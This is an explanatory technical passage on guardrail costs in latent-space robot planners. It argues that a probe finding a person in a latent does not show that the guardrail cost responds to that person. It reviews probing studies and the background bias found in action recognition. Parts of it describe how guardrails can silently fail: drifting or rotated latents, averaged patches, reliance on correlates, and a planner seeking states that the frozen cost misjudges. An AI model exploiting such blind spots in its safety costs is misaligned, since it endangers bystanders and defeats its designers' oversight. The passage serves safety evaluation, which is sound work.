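# Decodable information versus information a guardrail cost uses

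## How a planner with a guardrail cost works, and what a probe measures

A robot or a self-driving car can choose its actions by planning. It predicts the results of several courses of action, scores the predictions, and carries out the course with the best score. Some planners make these predictions in a learned latent space, which means they predict a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute from images, rather than the next camera image itself. Part of the score measures progress on the task. Another part, the guardrail cost, is meant to rule out plans that would do harm, whatever the task.

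To find out what those numbers contain, researchers train a small extra model, called a probe, to predict some fact from them, such as whether a person is in view. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the person, but that doesn't show that the guardrail cost responds to it. This is because of how the parts of the planner fit together.

### One planning step

An encoder turns the current image into a latent, which is a vector of numbers or, in many video models, a grid of vectors with one for each patch of the picture. A world model takes that latent and a proposed action and predicts the next latent. Feeding each prediction back in gives a whole imagined trajectory $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, before the robot has moved at all. Cost heads, which are functions from a latent to a single number, score the trajectory, and the planner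 looks for the action sequence with the lowest total:

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = C_{\text{task}}(z_T) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(z_t)$$

The task term compares the last predicted latent with the goal. The guardrail term sums the guardrail cost over every step, because a plan can reach the goal and still hit somebody on the way. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the guardrail cost counts relative to the task cost. The planner can sample many action sequences and keep the best, or follow the gradient of $J$ with respect to the actions. Either way, it executes only the first action or the first few, takes a new image and plans again. This is called model-predictive control.

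Suppose a robot arm has two candidate plans for fetching a cup. The direct plan has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 1, because it passes through the space where someone's hand is. The detour has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. With $\lambda = 10$, the totals are 12 and 5, so the arm takes the detour. With $\lambda = 1$, they are 3 and 5, so it takes the direct plan. If the guardrail head returns 0 for both plans, the arm takes the direct plan however large $\lambda$ is.

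Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a planner of this general kind at Meta. They trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, froze it, and then trained a 300-million-parameter world model on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The system could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data. It receives its goal as an image of the desired outcome. The task term in such planners is usually a simple distance. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes Euclidean distance between latents as the de facto planning cost, and *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes a planner called LeWorldModel that ranks action sequences by the distance from the last predicted latent to the goal latent.

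### LeCun's guardrails and the critics' question

The guardrail term comes from an architecture for planning machines that the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In this architecture, the cost of a state is the sum of an intrinsic cost and a critic. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost and never train it. The critic learns to forecast the intrinsic cost. In training, the system retrieves a past state from memory and adjusts the critic to match the intrinsic cost recorded some steps later. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the intrinsic cost should register.

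In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) divided the objectives as in the formula above. A task objective measures the distance to the goal, and immutable guardrail objectives apply to the entire predicted trajectory. The immutability may not extend to their weights. In the 2022 architecture, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of smaller costs, and a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights for each task. A cost function that nobody can alter can therefore still receive a weight too small to affect the plan.

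The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports the examples of guardrails that LeCun gave in August 2025. They include broad ones such as empathy and simple, low-level rules against running people over and against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Both low-level rules need some signal that a person is there. Critics have objected that LeCun does not specify what function would compute that signal. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on an online forum, notes that the guardrail terms are unspecified.

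In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) tried to fill the gap. In his reconstruction, people watch the robot's video and rate each frame on questions such as whether a human is in pain, a network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the designers freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. He worried mainly that the planner would find situations that the frozen network scores wrongly. A reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latents as its input, not video. Byrnes replied that this could make matters worse, because people would have to label latents whose contents they cannot read, and the latents would keep changing as the encoder learned while the cost stayed the same. A commenter on the other post also asked how anyone could point reliably to a human, or to anything, inside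 a world model that may be a "shifting inscrutable mess".

Another commenter replied to Byrnes that immutability is a matter of degree. Developers could update the world model slowly, or only between versions, and revise the cost and their tools for reading latents at the same pace. The frozen encoder of Assran and colleagues is the extreme case. Freezing stops the drift, but it also stops the encoder from learning anything new, and the designers must still find out which part of the latent represents the person.

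### What a probe measures

Researchers usually do that with a probe, which they train on frozen latents after the encoder is finished to predict a chosen feature. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the latent's entries and adds a constant, $u \cdot z + b$. For a yes-or-no feature, it predicts yes when the result is above a threshold. If the latent is a grid, researchers commonly average over the patches to get a single vector for a linear probe. An attentive probe learns which patches to attend to before it predicts, so it can detect a distant pedestrian who fills three of several hundred patches and whom averaging would obscure. Assran and colleagues evaluate their encoder with a four-layer attentive probe, which reaches 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. A larger probe can score higher for reasons largely unrelated to the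 encoder.

A feature is decodable from a latent if a stated class of probe predicts it, on stated data, better than a baseline. A probe can fail even when the latent contains information about the feature, as *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) shows with a small example. Let the feature $M$ be a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the latent store only $M^2$. The latent gives the size of $M$ exactly but not its sign, so no function of $M^2$ can predict $M$ with a mean squared error below 1, the error from always guessing zero.

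Use, unlike decodability, is defined by an intervention. For Su and Zhang, a classifier uses $M$ if setting $M$ to one value instead of another changes the distribution of its outputs. Similarly, a guardrail cost uses a person's presence if adding or removing the person, with all else in the scene held fixed, changes the cost's value. Decodability is a property of the latent and the probe together, so it can be measured without running the cost head, whose behavior determines use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from signals across much of the visual system but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

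### A cost at right angles to the person

The smallest case in which decodability and use come apart needs only two numbers. Let the first entry of the latent be 1 when a person is in view and 0 otherwise, and let the second measure how close the arm is to the edge of the table. Adding a person moves the latent along $v = (1, 0)$. Let the guardrail cost be $w \cdot z$ with $w = (0, 1)$, which is a sensible cost for not knocking things onto the floor. A linear probe with weights $(1, 0)$ detects people without a single error. The effect of a person on the cost is

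$$w \cdot (z + v) - w \cdot z = w \cdot v = 0$$

in every scene. Su and Zhang prove that decodability does not imply use with a construction of the same form: the latent holds $M$ and an independent quantity $Z$, and the classifier outputs the sign of $Z$.

Near misses like the one in this example can arise easily. The change in cost is $|w||v|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. For two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.03 for a latent with a thousand entries. Trained weights are not random, so this estimate doesn't predict how any actual guardrail will behave, but there is no particular reason to expect a cost head trained for some other purpose to respond much to people. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparable result for a network that solves Sudoku and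 mazes. Linear probes could read many task variables from the network's internal state, but deleting the probes' directions had about as much effect as deleting random ones.

Comparing average costs would not expose the problem either. If people in the recorded data tend to stand where the arm works near the table's edge, images with people will have a higher average cost, even though adding a person to an image never changes its cost.

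Real cost heads are mostly nonlinear, so $C(z+v) - C(z)$ can be zero in one scene and large in another. LeCun's rule about the arm should behave this way, because a bystander should raise the cost only of plans in which the arm swings. Testing such a guardrail only with the arm at rest would show no dependence on people and would not reveal whether the guardrail works.

The same geometry shows how drifting latents, which the critics ask about, can affect a guardrail. Suppose developers retrain the encoder and the new latents are the old ones, rotated. Distances between latents stay the same, so a task term based on distance works as before, and so does a newly trained linear probe. But the fixed $w$ now picks out a different feature of the scene, and after a 90-degree rotation, a guardrail cost that depended entirely on people can stop depending on them at all. Training does not necessarily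 prevent this. LeWorldModel's training objective has one term for predicting the next latent, which the rotation need not affect because the predictor can rotate along with the encoder. The other term pushes the latents towards a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and such a cloud looks the same after any rotation.

A successful probe shows that someone could train a guardrail cost to read the feature. A designer could copy the probe's weights into a cost head, which would then add a cost when people are present, at least on data like the probe's. The probe shows nothing about the guardrail cost already in the planner.

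A feature that a probe finds in the encoder's latents of real images is available to the guardrail only if it is also present in the predicted latents, which are what the guardrail scores. The two can differ. V-JEPA 2 is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model whose encoder is free to drop whatever is hard to predict. Meta AI describes this as one of the two ways such models handle uncertainty. People are among the things that are hard to predict, and LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that animate objects in video are much more difficult than inanimate ones. A person whom a probe finds easily in $z_0$ may therefore be partly or wholly missing from $z_5$, where the planned collision would happen. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) start from the related concern that latent predictions do not directly establish whether a robot will meet physical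 constraints, and they train separate models to extract motion and unsafe geometry.

### From a readable feature to a different plan

"The system knows that a person is there" can mean any of four claims, each with its own test. The tests use counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature, such as the same street with and without a pedestrian.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
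| Presence is decodable | Run the probe on new images of the same sort as its training images |
| Presence stays decodable on counterfactual pairs | Run the same probe, without retraining, on pairs that differ only in the person |
| The guardrail cost depends on presence | Compare the guardrail cost across each pair |
| The chosen plan depends on presence | Compare the actions that the planner selects across each pair |

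A probe can pass on ordinary images but fail on the pairs because it has learned to detect a correlate, such as the pavement instead of the pedestrian. It can also pass on the pairs even though the cost does not change, as in the two-number example. Finally, the cost can change without changing the plan. For example, if the presence of a person adds 3 to the cost of every candidate, the ranking stays the same.

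The task term can also change the plan, even without the guardrail. If it measures squared distance to a goal latent $g$, it responds to nearly every direction, including $v$, because adding a person changes it by $2v \cdot (z - g) + |v|^2$. If the goal image has nobody in it, the planner will tend to favour futures with nobody in view, including those where the camera has turned away. Someone who watched only the robot's behaviour could mistake this for caution, so the guardrail cost needs to be measured separately.

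Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested grades of this sort experimentally in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. It has no guardrail cost, so the output to watch is the movements. The feature they studied was task progress, the fraction of the trajectory still to go. They call a feature weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on data like the training data, strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate when the inputs change counterfactually, and steerable if pushing the internal state along the probe's direction makes the model act as though the feature had changed.

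An ordinary probe on the network's first language layer did very well on the weak grade of decodability, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", and left the images alone. The robot was now making no progress on the instructed task, but the probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably relied only on the video. A new probe, trained at a deeper layer on data that included swapped instructions, did respond to the swap, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability. That is rather generous, because they labelled every swapped example "no progress", and a probe could fit those labels just by detecting a mismatch between the words and the images.

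To test steerability, they shifted the first layer's state by the equivalent of 20% of the task. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the demonstration. They conclude that progress is not steerable. The test was small, with five injections in each of five demonstrations, and it shifted the state along the direction of a first-layer probe, the kind that had just failed the noun swap. The policy may still use progress along another direction. Changing the scene itself avoids this problem because it doesn't require guessing where in the latent the feature lies.

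## What a larger probe adds: control tasks and attentive probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, so when it succeeds, the encoder has already done most of the processing needed to recognise the feature. A probe with millions of parameters can do much of that processing itself. In the extreme case, a large network trained on raw pixels, with no encoder, could be an excellent person detector. Using a probe's accuracy as evidence about a cost head therefore requires knowing how much of that accuracy comes from the probe itself.

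### Random labels that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for language models by training the same probe on the same latents twice, once with real labels and once with meaningless ones. The real task was to tag each word in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. In the meaningless version, which they call a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. No encoder can have learned these tags during its own training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

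The latents came from ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra capacity added a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can memorise a tag for each word could do well on the real task without using much of what ELMo had learned about grammar.

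Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain large probes, didn't help. The same probe had a selectivity of 4.1 with dropout. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten worked much better. The smaller probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, but only 80.6% on the random ones.

The control score depends on the model as well as the probe, though. Hewitt and Liang's results suggest this, because the linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 26.0 on its first, where each word's identity may be easier to extract. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this directly on GPT-2, a small language model. If the probe did all the learning in a control task, it should do equally well on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. But resetting the weights lowered the accuracy of a probe with hidden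 layers on the random tags from 69.6% to 45.7%.

Control tasks can even rank readouts in the wrong order. Li and colleagues compared their probes with a prompting method, in which they trained a short prefix to go before each sentence so that GPT-2 would output the tag itself. The prefix reached 74.5% on the random tags and had the lowest selectivity of the three methods. But with the real tags and the reset network, it scored 13.1%, compared with 47.9% for the probe with hidden layers and 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. By this second check, the prefix learned the least on its own.

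The reset network seems the better test of the two, because it keeps the readout the same and removes exactly what the encoder learned in training. But it isn't a clean test either, since the noise in a random network may simply have made the prefix hard to train, as Li and colleagues suggest.

Both checks could be adapted to a planner's latents. For a driving encoder, a control task might assign each street a random yes or no and test whether the probe can predict that label from new images of the same streets. A probe that does this well can recognise streets, so it could also have learned "person present" by memorising which streets were busy in the training data. Testing on streets the probe has never seen rules out this memorisation, but both large and small probes can still use correlates that recur on every street.

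### How an attentive probe works

A video encoder's latent is a grid of patches, so the probe also has to combine them. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) points out that linear probes can underrate encoders whose training spreads information over many patches instead of collecting it in one summary vector.

Suppose the latent has $N$ patches, each a vector $x_i$ of $D$ numbers. An attentive probe has a learned query $q$, also a vector of $D$ numbers, which stays the same for every image. The probe takes the product of the query with each patch, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

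$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q \cdot x_j}}$$

It then uses these weights to average the patches into a single pooled vector, usually after multiplying each patch by a learned matrix $W$, and a linear classifier predicts the feature from the result:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i W x_i, \qquad \text{score} = u \cdot y + b$$

If the query were all zeros, every patch would get the weight $1/N$, and the probe would be a linear probe on the average patch. Training moves the query towards whatever distinguishes the useful patches. Most versions have several queries or "heads", each with its own weights, so one can pick out a face and another a hand.

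The attention step can add very few parameters. When each patch is represented by 1,024 numbers, a single query adds 1,024 parameters and eight queries add 8,192. Many designs also multiply the patches by a learned matrix before comparing them with the query, which adds about a million parameters. The probe that Meta's researchers use for the V-JEPA encoders also puts a small nonlinear network after the pooling, which makes the probe a full transformer block, the unit the encoder is built from.

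The probes in recent studies of video encoders are therefore fairly large networks. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, used one with two layers, eight heads and about 15.9 million parameters. A linear probe on a pooled vector of 1,024 numbers would need about 180,000 parameters for the 174 action classes in their main benchmark. They gave every encoder the same probe so that none benefited from a larger readout. This makes the comparison between encoders fair, but it doesn't make the probe resemble any particular cost head.

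Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, were more cautious and used both kinds of probe. They relied mainly on linear probes on averaged patches, which show what is directly available in the latent, and added attentive probes because averaging can hide where and when something happens. If only the attentive probe succeeds, the reason may be how it pools the patches or its extra layers, and the two explanations have different implications for a guardrail.

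### A person in two patches out of 196

An example with one feature separates the effect of pooling from that of size. Let the latent be a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all, and let a distant person cover two of them. Suppose that one entry of each patch vector is 0 for background and 1 for a person. The average of this entry over the grid is then

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 194 \times 0}{196} \approx 0.01$$

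with the person and 0 without.

If nothing else affected the entry, a linear probe on the average could still detect the person with a threshold of 0.005. But suppose lighting shifts the entry by the same amount in all 196 patches, and this amount varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.05. The person's contribution to the average is then a fifth of that standard deviation. If half of the scenes contain a person, the best threshold on the average is right only about 54% of the time.

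Suppose an attentive probe has a query that multiplies the same entry by 8 and ignores the rest. Each of the person's two patches gets a weight proportional to $e^8 \approx 2981$, and each background patch gets a weight proportional to 1. The person's patches together receive $5962/(5962+194)$, or about 97% of the weight, so the pooled entry is 0.97 with the person and 0 without. A lighting shift that is equal in every patch cancels out of the softmax weights and moves the pooled value by only about 0.05. This is small compared with 0.97, so the probe makes almost no mistakes.

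This attentive probe needs no hidden layers. A probe that took the entry's largest value over the grid would work just as well here, without a query. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the pooling.

A guardrail cost that averages its patches before scoring them, as the failure classifier in one robot safety filter does, has the same limitation as the linear probe. In the earlier example of the arm and the cup, the direct plan beat the detour by 3 on the task cost. If the hand in its path changed the guardrail cost by only 0.01, at a single step, the weight $\lambda$ would have to be almost 300 to make the arm take the detour. With that weight, if another difference between the plans, such as the arm covering a bright part of the table, changed the guardrail cost by 0.05, it would shift the total by about 15, far more than the hand would.

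The averaging cost would also weight people by how much of the image they fill rather than by how much danger they are in. Someone next to the camera who filled 60 patches would change the cost 30 times as much as the distant person, even if the person near the camera were well out of reach and the distant person's hand were next to the knife.

Real latents can also lose what a probe relies on without changing much overall. Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out random blocks of kitchen videos. For an encoder called VideoPrism, the latents before and after the heaviest damage still had a cosine similarity of 0.976, where 1 means the same direction, but the attentive probe's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 4.2%. A cost defined as the cosine similarity to a target latent could have changed only slightly while the latents lost nearly everything the probe had used.

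### Where a larger probe helps, and where it doesn't

In the worked example, the attentive probe has an ideal query. A real one has to learn its query from data, and a larger probe can perform worse than a smaller one. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tried to predict from video alone how hard a person was pushing or pulling on drawers, doors and cabinets. The person held a gripper that measured the force. The study's main probe was tiny. It applied the same weighted sum to every patch and took the largest result, so it had only one more parameter than there are numbers in a patch.

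To check whether the simpler probe had missed information, they also trained an attentive probe with about 4.3 million parameters on the last layer of several encoders. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured force within each period of contact, along with $R^2$. An $R^2$ of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average contact force, and a negative value means it does worse.

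| Encoder | Correlation, small probe | Correlation, attentive probe | $R^2$, small probe | $R^2$, attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.368 | 0.443 | −0.144 | 0.070 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.313 | 0.259 | −0.071 | −0.189 |
| VGGT-Ω | 0.215 | 0.149 | −0.087 | −0.086 |
| DINOv3 | 0.108 | 0.170 | −0.060 | −0.632 |

The larger probe improved both scores only for V-JEPA 2.1. With DINOv3, it tracked the rises and falls of the force a little better but got the amounts badly wrong, so whether force became "more decodable" depends on the score used.

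The losses are most likely due to a shortage of data, since the training set had only 724 short windows of video from 13 recordings to fit 4.3 million parameters. The comparison also somewhat favours V-JEPA, because Tristram and colleagues tried 36 configurations of the attentive probe, picked one by its results on V-JEPA and used it for all the encoders. The small probe had already decoded information about force from VideoMAEv2's latents, so the drop with the larger probe doesn't show that they contain less than that.

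On a second, larger dataset of robot manipulation, they ran a check similar to a control task. Nearly all the test tasks also appeared in the training data, so a probe might recognise the task and output its typical force. To test this, they predicted the force from the task's identity alone. The correlation was 0.02, against 0.20 for the small probe on V-JEPA 2.1, so recognising the task can't explain the probe's result.

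A larger probe also can't recover information the encoder has discarded. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) built TC-Bench, a dataset of satellite images of tropical cyclones, and tried to predict each storm's central air pressure from frozen latents. Linear probes did noticeably worse on intense storms, those with pressures below 980 hectopascals, than on moderate ones. If the probes had been too simple, larger ones should have closed the gap.

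On DINOv3 latents, a two-layer probe had an error of 0.382 on moderate storms and 0.473 on intense ones, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. A larger probe, a small transformer, lowered the error on moderate storms to 0.284 but raised it on intense ones to 0.503, more than doubling the gap between the two. On a dataset made up mostly of moderate storms, the average error alone would make the larger probe look better.

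The images contain more information than this. A modest network that Yao and colleagues trained directly on the pixels reached an error of about 0.4 on intense storms. They also found that DINOv3's latents for intense storms lie closer together and vary along fewer directions, which fits the idea that the encoder gives different storms nearly the same latents. Changing the encoder helped more than enlarging the probe. With V-JEPA 2, which was given short clips instead of single images, the error was 0.334 on intense storms, still higher than the 0.235 on moderate ones. A guardrail could have the same problem if its encoder represents ordinary scenes well but barely distinguishes between the rare ones in which somebody is about to get hurt.

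### Matching the probe to the cost head

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a formal version of the idea that information depends on who has to extract it. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear probes on the average patch. Let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve when it predicts the feature $Y$ from the latent $Z$, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ be the lowest it can achieve without the latent. The usable information is the improvement:

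$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much less. In the 196-patch example, a person is present half the time, so there is 1 bit to learn. Attentive probes can extract practically all of it from that one entry, while linear probes on its average can extract less than 0.01 bits.

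Under this definition, an encoder is useful because it can increase the information available to a simple family by doing computation that the family cannot do. It cannot increase the Shannon information about people beyond what the pixels already contain, and it may lose some.

A cost head with a given architecture also defines a family, the set of all functions it could compute with different weights. This family must contain the probe for a successful probe to show that such a head could respond to the feature. For a failed probe to be evidence that the head couldn't, the probe's family must contain every function the head could compute. Even then, the probe may have failed for lack of training data, as some of the attentive probes in the force study probably did. For both success and failure to be informative, the probe needs the same input, patch pooling and capacity as the cost head.

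It is easy to forget to match the probe's input to the guardrail's, because studies often report an encoder's best layer. Joseph and colleagues trained probes to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. Accuracy rose from near chance to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Tristram and colleagues found a similar pattern for force when the camera was on the gripper. In V-JEPA 2.1, the correlation was about 0.5 through much of the later half of the network, fell to 0.23 near the end and was 0.42 at the output. A probe on the best layer would overstate the information available to a guardrail that reads the output. A guardrail scores predicted latents, so a matched probe has to run on those as well.

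Planning results suggest that a mismatch between decodable information and the information a planner uses can matter in practice. With the large attentive probe of Alrasheed and colleagues, VideoMAEv2 classified actions much more accurately than VideoPrism (51.8% against 29.9%). When they attached the same small world model and planner to each encoder and gave it degraded images of simulated robot tasks, the planner completed 1 of 180 attempts with VideoMAEv2 and 12 with VideoPrism. This reversal is weak evidence because both counts are so low and the two tests used different videos and tasks. Still, VideoMAEv2's large lead on the probe did not lead to better planning.

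A hand-written cost with no trainable weights, such as the distance to a fixed goal latent, is the only member of its family. The only probe that matches it is the cost itself, so it makes sense to skip the probe and measure how the cost changes when a person enters the scene.

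## When the surroundings stand in for the person

A probe can match a cost head in input, pooling and capacity and still detect a correlate of the person, such as the pavement, instead of the person. It will then do well on any test images from similar streets. Researchers studying how networks recognise human actions have measured this kind of substitution for about ten years, at first by hiding the person.

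### Recognising actions with the person blacked out

*Human Action Recognition without Human* (He, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2016) tested a network trained to sort short videos into 101 actions, mainly sports and playing musical instruments. The researchers blacked out the centre of every frame, where the person usually was, and ran the network without retraining it. It still classified 47.42% of the videos correctly, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 56.91% with only the centre visible and 84.30% on whole frames. The network was therefore nearly as accurate with the surroundings alone as with the person alone.

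Half of the network processed still frames and the other half processed motion. The motion half was more accurate on whole frames, but with the centre blacked out its accuracy fell from 80.33% to 26.80%, while the still-frame half's fell only from 74.86% to 45.33%. The information that remained was mostly the appearance of the place. But the mask covered a central area and didn't follow anyone's outline, so parts of people stayed visible in some videos, and the "person only" version included whatever was right behind the person.

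Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured the same bias with a linear probe. They trained the probe to predict the action in the same collection of 101, using features from a network that other researchers had trained only to recognise types of place. It was right 59.7% of the time. The people were still in the frames, so the features may also have contained information about them.

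Choi and colleagues then trained an action network with two penalties. One penalized features from which a second network could predict the type of place, and the other penalized the action network for confident guesses when the people were masked. The second network's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, and the action network transferred better to three other video collections. The largest relative gain, 14%, was on a collection of dives, where the scene is nearly always the same and is little help in identifying the dive.

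### People pasted onto the wrong background

Masking measures what a network can do with the background alone. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) tests whether networks rely more on the person or the background when the two suggest different actions. The software cuts the person out of one clip and pastes them into a clip of a different action, after erasing the original person and filling the hole with plausible background. The result might be someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. On average, the 74 action-recognition networks tested on such clips named the person's action 16.8% of the time and the background's action 29.5% of the time.

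The pasting itself could cause errors, so Chung and colleagues also pasted people onto backgrounds from other clips of the same action. One of the stronger networks scored 69.6% on these clips and 18.2% when the background came from a random other action, a difference too large for the visible seams to explain.

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested newer models on the same clips in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*. One was CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and is now the image encoder in many later systems. Given a single frame per clip, it named the person's action in 4.32% of the clips and the background's in 15.07%. In the other 80% it chose one of the remaining 398 actions, so it was mostly just failing at the task. To include language models that accept video, Zhou and colleagues also ran an easier version with five choices: the person's action, the background's action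 and three random others.

| Model | Choices | Person's action (%) | Background's action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | 400 | 11.71 | 26.24 |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32 | 15.07 |
| SigLIP2, similar to CLIP | 400 | 4.06 | 20.01 |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81 | 55.41 |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25 | 53.66 |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46 | 58.91 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.29 | 48.84 |
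| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.73 | 48.39 |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. The larger InternVL3 chose the person's action about five percentage points more often than the smaller one, but it chose the background's action at nearly the same rate. Nearly all of its net gain came from choosing the three random answers less often, in 5.9% of the clips compared with 10.9% for the smaller model. The extra parameters made it better at recognising actions but did not make the background less distracting. Giving InternVL3 more frames per clip improved both scores, presumably because the person moves while the background mostly stays still.

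The effect's strength depends on the background. When the background came from a weather forecast clip, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time. When it came from a ballet or clarinet clip, CLIP never predicted the background's action, since people dance ballet and play the clarinet in many kinds of rooms.

The background score mixes reliance on places with reliance on objects, because the software counts anything a person is holding or using as background. When it cuts out someone drinking coffee, the mug stays in the background. "Cutting pineapple" was among the five backgrounds that misled CLIP most, and a pineapple in the clip gives some support to that answer. Either kind of reliance could be a problem for a robot's guardrail. For example, a knife lying on a counter is correlated with a person holding one.

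These experiments all test recognition of what a person is doing, but a guardrail may only need to detect that somebody is there. *ContextShift* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It tests object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find, on images that place objects against controlled backgrounds, ranging from ones where the object rarely appears to ones where it nearly always does. In unusual contexts, the detectors tended to propose no box at all rather than a low-confidence one. If that holds for people, lowering the confidence threshold would recover few of those missed. The detectors also did worse in the most typical contexts, and did best between the two extremes. Both effects also appeared in unaltered real images.

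### What it costs to ignore the background

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to make Slow-Only focus more on the person, training it from scratch on 50 actions each time. One removed the background from every video. Another, which they call Weighted Focus, gives the network an outline of the person and lets it learn how strongly to weight the features inside and outside the outline. A third doubled the training set by adding clips that put people in front of unrelated places.

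| Network and training data | Ordinary videos (%) | Person's action, swapped clips (%) | Background's action, swapped clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 |
| Slow-Only, background removed | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Weighted Focus | 52.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| Slow-Only, with unrelated places added | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Weighted Focus, with unrelated places added | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.9 |

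The methods that nearly eliminated errors caused by the background also halved accuracy on ordinary videos. Weighted Focus alone did not lower that accuracy, but it reduced the errors only from 23.4% to 19.6%. We should expect this tradeoff if the background helps predict the action in ordinary videos, because a network that ignores the background loses useful information. A developer who picks a guardrail by its accuracy on ordinary recordings will therefore tend to pick one that uses the surroundings.

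In *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025) appear to have found a fix that sacrifices less accuracy. After ordinary training, their video version of CLIP scored 68.87% on whole frames, 50.27% on backgrounds with the person masked, and 12.08% on people with the background masked. When they masked the background in half of the training videos, the score on people alone rose to 26.08%, and the score on whole frames fell by only 0.6 points.

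But the score on backgrounds alone barely changed either, at 49.24%. The network had become better at recognising the action from the person alone, but it could still predict the action from the background almost as well as before. Similarly, a guardrail might give a high cost to a person against a blank wall and still rely mostly on the surroundings in a full scene, so a test with blank backgrounds would be too easy.

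### A 95% accurate probe that barely responds to the person

The reason that ordinary training produces this behaviour is visible in a model with two features. Let $P$ be $+1$ if a person is in view and $-1$ if not, and let $C$ be $+1$ if there is a pavement and $-1$ if not. Each value is equally common, and the two features agree in 95% of images, which makes their correlation $\rho = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. The latent has two entries. The first is the person plus random noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and the second is the pavement, exactly:

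$$z = (P + \varepsilon,\; C)$$

A least-squares probe predicts $P$ as $w_P z_1 + w_C z_2$, with the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. Setting the derivatives of that error to zero gives two equations:

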